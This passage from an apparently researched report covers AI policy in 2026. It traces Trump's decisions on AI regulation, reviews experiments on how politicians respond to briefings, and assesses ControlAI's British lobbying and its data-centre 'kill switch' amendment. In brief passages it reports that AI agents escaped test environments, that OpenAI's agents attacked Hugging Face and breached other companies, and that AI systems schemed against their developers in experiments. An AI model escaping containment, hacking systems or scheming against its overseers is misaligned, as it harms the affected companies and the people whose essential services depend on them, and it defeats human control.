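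The idea seemed well suited to a president who disliked regulation. Many executives supported it, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. In separate conversations, they told Trump they were worried about who would run the body and said it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They preferred to keep things as they were. Trump did not agree to set up the body, which frustrated some of his staff.

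As far as has been reported, none of the three told Trump that AI was safe. They only had to convince him that this particular remedy was bad. So Hugging Face changed what some of Trump's aides believed but did not get them the policy they wanted from him.

### From "hoax" to a signed accord

An Anthropic researcher resigned over the fear that AI could cause human extinction, and his post about it drew more than 150 million views. When reporters asked Trump on 10 September whether he shared that concern, he said he did not and that he worried only about failing to win in AI. He told another reporter, "We'll always have something to stop them," according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s going to be fine’*.

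Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He then phoned Huang, who was on stage at an event run by a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and told the audience over the speaker that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Financial Express, 2026). So by then he had heard the extinction argument and rejected it. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that the leading AI companies were putting less effort into convincing the president than into working with lawmakers.

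Yet on 29 September Trump hosted company heads at the White House and signed a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors on whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to ensure that those systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That phrase fairly describes what had happened to Hugging Face, so Trump signed a promise to try to prevent something very similar. But he called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz (2026), and nobody can enforce it in court.

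The accord also avoided the objection that had stopped Hassabis's plan. Each company would choose its own auditor and set up its own board committee, so no new body would have power over all of them. That may be why Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk could accept it.

The order Trump signed the same day to rename AI "Super Intelligence" changed only wording, but he has taken a personal interest in enforcing it. By December he was scolding a Fox News presenter for using the old term and promising that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the new one compulsory, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), which relays The Atlantic. Lawyers doubt that the commission has the power to do this, and Trump still sometimes says "AI".

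### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to Trump and Wiles. Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Some of the officials who had pushed for more scrutiny therefore have a formal role, which they lacked when Sacks made his call in May.

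The task force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it adopted a charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Officials had left control out of the June order, so its inclusion is some progress for people worried about it. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

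Several facts suggest the report will be cautious. Huang sits on the council that will study the risks, and Sacks appears to be its co-chair. Before his appointment, Clayton had rejected a pause in development and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared AI to aviation, saying the government had promoted both that industry and its safety. Under his charter, the group is meant to address threats without overregulating.

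In the most recent step, members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines for the accord. By 31 December the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will monitor their models. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to check whether companies keep their word, but the White House statement, as CNA summarises it, mentions no penalty for missing them. iDNES.cz reported the day after the meeting that Trump still did not share the fear of losing control of AI.

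### The case for a light touch

Trump has often heard the case made by accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Their first argument is about China. Trump said in September that the United States was about a year ahead, and he thinks that whichever country wins in AI wins overall. If that is right, safety reviews that slow American companies could leave a rival government with the most powerful systems.

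Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, accept that waiting 90 days is a real disadvantage in a fast race. They also cite Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, which makes it unclear whether the government's testing centre could keep up. These are good objections to a long review, but they are weaker against a 30-day one, and weaker still because a company can continue its research while officials test a finished model.

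The economic argument is that AI investment, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, is supporting American growth. Trump has called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". The argument is a good reason to care about what a safety rule costs, but it is irrelevant to how likely a catastrophe is.

Sacks argues that existing law is largely enough, because companies are already liable for harmful products and so have a reason to keep them under control. With this approach, officials don't have to guess in advance which models are dangerous. But courts award damages after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the worst outcomes less than it should.

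Vance worries instead about the companies' motives. In September he said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and he called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, and Sacks has warned that almost any guardrail could consolidate power in a few of them. But those who oppose regulation have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, and Sacks's firm has stakes in SpaceX and many AI startups. Some administration officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking rules. A company that wants an advantage over its rivals can still be right about the danger.

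Vance also does not oppose all government action. He had suggested compelling the companies only months earlier, and he is among the officials worried that attackers could use AI against local water and power utilities.

### Why Trump decided as he did

The simplest explanation is that Trump dislikes regulation and wants to beat China. This fits nearly everything he did, from revoking Biden's order to preferring an unenforceable accord. It also fits his public statements, so it relies least on leaks. If he approved the export controls on Anthropic, however, they fit it badly.

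Frazier and Rozenshtein instead stress access, writing that AI policy depended on whomever the president "happened to talk to last". That describes 21 May well, but access seems to explain the timing of his decisions better than their direction. Wiles works with him every day, yet by September his aides had had little luck convincing him that AI has significant downsides. Last-minute callers succeeded when they asked him to do less, which he was inclined to do anyway.

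Donations are harder to assess because both sides gave. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, but in May Trump cancelled the order that OpenAI's lobbyist broadly supported. Huang gave money for the new White House ballroom, Meta made a similar pledge, and both companies' leaders got the outcome they wanted on the standards body. The money may have helped all of them get a hearing, but it doesn't predict who won.

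Trump may also distrust the people who warn him. He has said that critics of AI are playing into the hands of China and of "political people", and his officials' quarrel with Anthropic is unlikely to have helped Amodei persuade him. But Bessent and Wiles, his own appointees, also failed to convince him, so distrust of outsiders is at most part of the explanation.

The last possibility is that company heads cancelled out one another's influence. Administration officials have told executives that it is hard to build agreement in the White House when the industry is divided and its leaders phone Trump directly. Trump signed the accord, which all six companies supported, while the standards body had three powerful opponents and stalled. But the accord also asked for much less, which could also explain the different outcomes. Trump does not seem to have faced a demanding proposal that the whole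 industry supported, so this explanation remains untested.

All of these explanations depend on private conversations, and almost everything published about those conversations comes from unnamed sources. *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) says that Politico's account of the divided West Wing relied on two senior officials. Many other outlets then repeated Politico's and the Washington Post's reporting, so there are far fewer sources than articles. Officials who lost the argument in May also had a motive to blame a surprise phone call rather than the president's own views. The orders, Trump's posts and remarks, and the denials by Musk and Meta are on the record, but they show only what Trump did and how he justified it, not whose advice was decisive.

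## What do experiments on politicians show about changing their minds?

Nobody can test whether Trump would have signed the order in May 2026 without Sacks's phone call. Randomised experiments avoid this problem. The main ones involved American state legislators, Brazilian mayors and Danish councillors, and one of the largest was about AI.

### Emails about AI

In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each email contained a story, expert information or, in the control group, only some background on the think tank (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Each also presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China,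 and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

The emails invited legislators to a webinar. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register, or attended. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. Legislators of both parties responded about equally to competition and ethics.

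Those percentages are relative to the control group's rate, and few politicians click on anything in an unsolicited email. A trial on behavioural health, *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, gives an idea of the usual rate. Researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators in 2021. Of these, 18.7% opened the first email, 3.2% clicked on a link and 0.3% asked for a consultation. If 3% of the Schiffs' control group engaged, expert information would have raised that to about 3.8% and stories to 4%, or eight to ten more offices per thousand emails. The Schiffs also counted webinar sign-ups, so their base rate may have been higher. Even with a base rate of 10%, the gain would have been only about three percentage points.

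A click also shows only that someone in the office, perhaps an assistant, was curious enough to open a page, not that the politician was persuaded. The behavioural health trial suggests that even this curiosity fades quickly. Legislators were more likely to open emails that included local data and economic evidence (22.8%, against 18.5% in the control group), but they clicked on the links at almost the same rate (3.3% and 2.9%).

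The Schiffs sent their emails a year before ChatGPT came out, and legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were the most likely to engage. Some of the interest may have come from the subject's novelty, which has since worn off. The experiment is good evidence that an advocate doesn't have to choose between stories and facts to get a politician's attention, but it did not test whether either changes a vote.

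Stories do not always help, either. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five trials in which Penn State researchers emailed fact sheets to lawmakers already active on substance use. Lawmakers clicked more often when the sender wrote about their own experience or reasons for studying the subject. Stories about other people did not increase clicks and sometimes reduced them. The Schiffs' stories were about other people and still worked, perhaps because their control email offered so little to click on. The Penn State emails without a story still had a fact sheet.

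### Mayors in Brazil

The closest thing to an experiment on heads of government took place in late 2016 at a convention in Brasília, where mayors came for training before starting their four-year terms. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling these mayors about research would change what their towns did. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable legal power over local policy, so they resemble presidents more than state legislators do.

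The sample covered 1,818 towns. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters, which tell people when their taxes are due and that most people pay on time. An instructor presented the results of several trials of these letters to the 37.9% of invited mayors who came, took questions and gave out a printed summary. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders. They reached at least one official in 81% of the towns.

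In the control group, 31.7% of towns sent reminder letters. Among towns whose mayors were invited to the session, the share was just under four percentage points higher. Hjort and colleagues attributed the whole difference to the mayors who attended, which implies that attending raised the share by 10.3 points. They compared invited mayors with uninvited ones because mayors keen enough to attend might have sent letters anyway. The estimate for attending is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

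The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. The instructor had said that the letters increase tax payments by about 12%. When officials were asked to guess this figure more than a year later, those in the control group were off by about seven percentage points on average, and attending the session cut the error by a fifth. Both mayors' and tax officials' guesses improved, so the mayors seem to have passed the information on to their staff.

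This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to brief a leader, but Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose an easy case. Reminder letters are cheap, simple and not obviously controversial, and mayors had already told the researchers that they wanted more tax revenue. The evidence itself may also have had little effect, since the mayors might have responded to a plain recommendation. Advocates of AI regulation have a harder task because they have no trials showing how much a law would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

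### Briefings and lobbying in state legislatures

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested whether briefing legislators on real bills made them more likely to support those bills. He worked for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in a Southern state that he does not name. He told the Niskanen Center that he prepared material on 16 bills, met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four randomly chosen bills.

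Zelizer measured support by cosponsorship, or publicly signing on to a bill. On average, nearly 10% of legislators cosponsored a veterans' bill, and a briefing raised the rate by about five percentage points. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), which covers this experiment and two others, concludes that information works mainly by making legislators less uncertain. Information had the most effect on bills that suited their ideology. The position of Trump's late callers in May also suited his. Zelizer also found that legislators took cues from close colleagues, and that a cue and a briefing together had more effect than he would have expected from their separate effects.

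The legislators in Zelizer's study heard from someone who worked for the legislature. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether lobbyists could have the same effect. Its first experiment, in the same legislature, again concerned 16 veterans' bills. A legislative staffer briefed some legislators, and a citizen advocate gave the same information to others. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and knew many of its members.

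The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by four percentage points, while the advocate's had no detectable effect, even though he met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. Camp and colleagues think the staffer was more credible because he was nonpartisan and worked inside the institution. That is plausible, but they tested only one staffer and one advocate, so the result could also reflect other differences between the two individuals. The staffer's effect is also uncertain, because the raw difference of more than ten points shrank to four after the researchers adjusted for the bills he happened to be given.

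The other three experiments, in a Northeastern state, also found no effect. A college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed around 200 legislators at a time about funding for higher education and asked them to tweet their support. These are weaker tests of persuasion, partly because a politician can easily support a budget item without saying so on social media. In two of them, the control group also received the request, so the comparison shows only that adding a page of research had no effect. In the third, no legislator in either group tweeted.

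Camp and colleagues also summarise two lobbying experiments by other researchers. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, although there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying legislators' aides raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner, but did not work in the capitol building. In these two experiments and the veterans' one, the result depended on who spoke or where, which suggests that improving the text of a briefing will help an advocate only to a limited extent.

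### How politicians weigh evidence

A politician may listen to a briefing and still misread the evidence. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to interpret information so that it supports what one already believes or wants to be true. Suppose that councillors see this invented table about two schools:

| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 120 | 80 |
| School B | 60 | 20 |

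School A has 120 satisfied parents, twice as many as School B, but School B has the higher share, 75% against 60%. When the schools are labelled only A and B, nobody has a reason to prefer either answer. If School A is private and School B is public, a councillor who favours private schools can stop at the number of satisfied parents and conclude that School A is better, but one who favours public schools has a reason to work out the percentages.

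In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked Danish councillors to interpret information about public and private services. Councillors were more likely to misread it when the correct answer went against their views. The researchers expected more evidence to help, but it made the councillors' existing views matter more.

The Brazilian research points the other way. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their town. The officials had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn the result of a real study. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Afterwards they answered the question again.

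We can describe their response with a simple formula:

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *w* is the weight an official gives to the study, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its result completely). The average was about 0.32, so an official who expected a gain of 0.6 standard deviations (a common unit for test scores) and then learned that the study had found 0.3 would typically revise their estimate to about 0.5. Around a quarter of the officials reported no change, although some may have changed their estimates by too little for the questionnaire to record.

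On average, these officials did not resist results that contradicted their views. The most likely reason they differed from the Danish councillors is the subject. Left and right have long disagreed about whether private companies should provide public services, and a Danish councillor has probably taken a side. Few mayors have a political stake in the exact effect of a childcare programme. If this explanation is right, leaders are easier to persuade with evidence about AI before their party has taken a position on it.

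The officials were less good at judging how reliable a study was, and gave too little weight to sample size. If sample size is all that determines a study's precision, then *w*/(1 − *w*) should rise in proportion to the sample. One study in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but by this measure the officials gave it only 1.8 times the weight.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found something similar in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). According to Hjort and colleagues, the policymakers in that study reacted too little to the size of confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. Unlike the Brazilian officials, they also gave more weight to good news than to bad. "Good news" here means that a programme worked better than expected, so the finding doesn't directly show whether leaders play down warnings of danger.

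A leader who pays little attention to uncertainty may be easier to alarm about AI, but also easier to reassure. Hinton's personal estimate of the chance of extinction might move such a leader almost as much as a study would, and an adviser who says the chance is close to zero, with equally little evidence, could have just as much influence.

### From a mayor to a head of government

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens and found that the two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. This makes experiments on voters more useful as a guide to politicians, and it is some reason to think that a prime minister would react to an argument much as a mayor would. But people who respond alike in an experiment may still behave very differently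 when one of them is leading a country.

Staff account for part of the difference. The Brazilian mayors heard the instructor in person, whereas a head of government is more likely to get a summary from an adviser, who may leave out the argument or change its emphasis. Going through staff can also help an advocate, since the staffer in the veterans' experiment succeeded where the advocate failed. The AI Security Institute was in a similar position when it wrote to Burnham. Researchers have begun to study advisers' and staffers' views on AI. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists work with Chung and Kim on how legislative staffers and policy experts in South Korea want to govern AI, though that work concerns their preferences and not what would change their minds.

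National leaders also have less time. More than 60% of the invited mayors did not come to the session, even though they had travelled to the convention for training. Biden spent 70 minutes on his final review of the 2023 order, but his staff had already worked on it for months. An outsider with a new argument could not count on nearly that much time.

The stakes and the opposition are also much greater with AI. Reminder letters cost a town very little, and anyone is unlikely to lobby a mayor against them. Some of the veterans' bills did have opponents, such as the business groups that disliked a proposal on paid time off. But an AI rule could affect hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the company heads who object to it can call the president directly. Most of these experiments measure how well a message works when few people are arguing against it, so they probably overstate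 its effect on a national leader. High stakes could make a message more effective if they lead a leader to study the evidence more carefully, but Trump's decisions in 2026 give little sign of that.

A head of government has usually also spoken publicly about AI. A mayor who had never mentioned reminder letters could adopt them without admitting a mistake. Trump has told an audience that "the whole thing is a hoax", and would have to take that back or explain it away. The Danish results suggest that sending him more evidence might not help. A new leader with no stated position on AI is much more like the Brazilian mayors, who were about to begin their terms.

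Finally, some of these experiments deliberately left out the most powerful politicians. In one of the higher education experiments, the college's lobbyist insisted on contacting all the party leaders, so Camp and colleagues could not assign them at random. Another experiment left out the leaders of both chambers and the heads of key committees. Lobbyists evidently think leaders are too important to contact at random, so we know little about what persuades them.

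### What to expect from one briefing

Emails are easy to send, but by the figures above, an advocate might have to send a hundred to get one more office to click. Small improvements are possible. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four trials in which the changes that most often helped were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients based on their committee.

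The effect of a meeting depends on who holds it. Zelizer's briefings raised the chance that a legislator would cosponsor a bill by about five percentage points. He covered four bills with each legislator, so he gained roughly one extra cosponsor for every five meetings. A single contact from an outside lobbyist will probably produce no measurable change. The experiments on such contact were too small to rule out a modest effect, but they are not evidence for one.

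The mayors are the best available guide to how national leaders would respond. If advocates briefed 20 heads of government and the Brazilian result carried over completely, about two would adopt a measure they would not otherwise have adopted, with a margin of error from none to four. This estimate is optimistic even for a cheap, uncontroversial measure, such as asking an existing agency to report regularly on dangerous AI capabilities. No experiment gives a figure for a licensing law or a treaty, but a single briefing is presumably much less likely to produce either.

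Persistence may improve the odds. Scott et al. (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, sent state legislative offices up to 75 emails over 13 months, summarizing research on subjects in the news, and answered any questions the offices sent back. They conclude that this increased legislators' use of research in public statements, which is a much smaller step than passing a law.

Advocates who count their own successes can easily overestimate their influence, because some politicians would have acted anyway. Roughly 42% of the towns whose mayors attended the session in Brasília sent reminder letters. The instructor might have taken credit for all of them, but the control group suggests that about three quarters of those towns would have sent the letters without her.

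## Does it work to tell politicians plainly that AI could cause human extinction?

ControlAI, a non-profit based in Britain, opens by telling politicians that superintelligence could cause human extinction, then asks them to publicly back binding regulation. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement, although people had told the group when the campaign began in December 2024 that lawmakers would never sign one with such strong wording.

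The group emails politicians it has never met, gives a 45-minute briefing to those who accept, and asks them to sign a short written statement. It then encourages signatories to act publicly, for example by speaking in a debate or sponsoring an amendment.

### Inside a briefing

García Martínez described her first months as a policy adviser at ControlAI in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She started by looking for parliamentarians already interested in AI, but this was slow. Cold emails reached more people, as long as she kept following up, because busy politicians tend to answer whatever is at the top of their inbox. At the end of each meeting, she tried to get an introduction to a colleague.

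She estimates that 80% to 85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems.

García Martínez advises against simply asserting that AI could cause extinction. The listener will ask how, and she thinks an adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to answer convincingly. Instead, she quotes the 2023 extinction statement and hands over its list of signatories, pointing out Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the main AI companies. Politicians read the list and sometimes remark on a name, such as Bill Gates. She then admits that the list surprised her too, asks what could be worrying these people, and spends the rest of the briefing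 answering that question.

She first explains how developers make AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and broadly understand what it will do. To make a modern AI system, developers instead feed large amounts of data into a neural network, an algorithm loosely inspired by the brain, which learns its abilities from patterns in the data. ControlAI describes AI as "grown, not built". Even the developers can learn little about how the network works by looking inside it.

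Replying to readers on the forum LessWrong, leticiagarcia (2025) wrote that some politicians assume an AI system behaves in a certain way because an engineer programmed it to. Anyone who believes this will probably think of loss of control as a bug that the engineer can fix. Explaining that nobody wrote the behaviour makes loss of control easier to take seriously.

She then describes experiments in which AI systems schemed against their developers, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. Some politicians object that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

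That is a fair answer about motives, but the opening still depends on authority. A list of signatories shows politicians who is worried, but not how many equally qualified people disagree. A complete briefing would mention that some experts consider loss of control implausible, as the 2026 international scientific report acknowledges.

### The record to May 2026

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

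The fullest account of what happened next is an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and some of whose founders work there. ControlAI could also comment on a draft. The two declared this conflict of interest and invited criticism. Much of their data comes from ControlAI, so their assessment is closer to an advocate's own report than to an independent audit.

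ControlAI's campaign reportedly had 125 signatories from several parties by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in other legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings with politicians, and about 48.5% of those it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards.

The success rate may have risen because the pitch improved, because AI was in the news more, or because signing is easier after dozens of colleagues have signed. The two rates may also measure slightly different things, because the later one leaves out anyone who supported the campaign before their meeting.

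The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk since the campaign began, and a Commons committee has approved another debate. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Over a similar period in the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI was also briefing politicians in Germany, where its work was at an earlier stage. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* announces plans for a presence in all the other G7 countries. The figures from abroad are mostly a measure of the group's effort, because they count meetings, not commitments.

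### What a signature is worth

Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the 48.5% cannot be applied to Parliament as a whole. About 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed by May 2026. To measure its effect properly, ControlAI would have to compare everyone it emailed with similar politicians it did not email, as the researchers did with the Brazilian mayors.

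Many signatories did not need a briefing. If all 160 meetings were with different politicians who had not yet signed, a 48.5% signing rate would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, must have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting. This is a rough estimate, since the exact number of meetings and repeat visits is unclear. Emails from constituents explain only a small part of those 47. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with five to ten signatures.

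Signatures took fairly little staff time. About three people worked on the British campaign for 16 months, or roughly eight working days per signature. If all of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees are counted, although they also did other work, the figure rises to between five and eight weeks.

The statement is milder than the briefing. Signatories correctly note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They also agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise in 2024, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. lgonza and the co-author class signing as a demanding commitment, which seems an overstatement.

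Still, a public signature is better evidence than a pleasant meeting. Few politicians would have signed if nobody had asked them, so ControlAI probably caused most of the signatures. It is much less clear how many signatories changed their minds or would defy their party in a vote.

There is no public evidence that the campaign has influenced a head of government. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office before May 2026, but Burnham did not become prime minister until July. When he warned of a tipping point that November, the only advice he was known to have received was from the AI Security Institute and company heads. ControlAI mostly reaches backbenchers, while AI companies have had hundreds of meetings with ministers.

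### The shutdown amendment

The campaign's most concrete product is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced to protect essential services from cyberattacks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with its input, and a cross-party group of MPs tabled it on 18 March 2026. The 11 co-sponsors included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

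The amendment, which Computer Weekly called a "kill switch", would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or the AI systems in it. The full text is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. That could mean large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises, and ministers would have to publish six-monthly reports on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence.

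The campaign opens by warning of extinction, but the proposal it led to is mainly about infrastructure and national security. That focus may have made the proposal easier for MPs to support, but it also shows that ControlAI's allies adapt their language when they write law.

Parliament had not decided on the amendment by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The amendment was among those up for debate in the Commons on 16 June. It evidently did not get into the bill, since Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar power in the Lords that September. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their agents had escaped test environments and breached other companies, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

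Sobel's text was already four months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so in Kingdon's terms the solution existed before the policy window opened. The government still rejected the idea. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, says the government argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere. That is a good objection to the amendment as a defence against superintelligence, which a company could build abroad, but it is weaker if an AI system in a British data centre is attacking British hospitals.

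Ministers were already considering other powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers might restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a new government clause, possibly the same amendment, that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

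ControlAI's campaign may have helped bring this about. But the summer's incidents gave ministers a reason to act anyway, and the AI Security Institute had always needed companies' permission to test their models.

Sobel planned a separate bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and Burnham's government has said a ban is not the right approach.

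### Eight other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other campaigns and conclude that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable one. The table uses their figures, except that the last column is calculated here to count only MPs.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Support gained | MPs per month |
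|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 125 lawmakers in 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers in 5.5 years | About 3 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs in 12 months | About 7 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion on climate law | 412 MPs in 3.5 years | About 10 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | Over 130 MPs at its peak, over 15 years | Under 1 |
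| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | About 50 MPs in 3 years | 1 to 2 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | Over 375 parliamentarians in 40 years | Under 1 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 councillors in 2 months | Not applicable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledged their votes | 223,737 voters in 12 months | Not applicable |

ControlAI's campaign looks less exceptional if we count only MPs. It recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour did, and more slowly than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. Peers and members of the smaller legislatures make up almost two thirds of ControlAI's total, and several of the other campaigns did not count them.

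ControlAI had the hardest start of the campaigns compared. When it began, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. In contrast, most voters already wanted a referendum on the EU when the People's Pledge began, and the Big Ask had 120 to 150 staff and about 200,000 letter-writers. Given ControlAI's start, persuading 46 MPs with three people is a good result. But supporters of ControlAI selected the comparison campaigns, and signing a parliamentary motion is a different commitment from joining a caucus, so the ranking means little.

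The Big Ask is the most useful comparison because it led to a law. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it two years later. By June 2026, 18 months into its own campaign, ControlAI had an amendment that the government did not want.

### Accounts from Washington

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, describes 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023, while working on projects for the Center for AI Safety. He had expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but many found it plausible or were already worried. Most of them still had no plans to do anything about it. They were glad that someone else was working on the problem, and they had many other priorities. Only around 10% of offices were seriously interested in legislation. Akash thinks most of the trip's value came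 from finding about four staffers who cared about extinction risk and could help advance a bill.

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws and held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. He wrote this in a 2025 appeal for donations, when the organisation was about to run out of money, so he had a reason to stress its successes.

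In the accounts from both London and Washington, politicians and their staff knew little about AI, wanted to learn and had almost no time. They were also polite whatever they thought, so García Martínez and Akash judged meetings by what people did afterwards, such as making introductions.

Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could be catastrophic, while Akash met many who already took the idea seriously. This may be because Akash had emailed technology specialists and the extinction statement came out during his visit.

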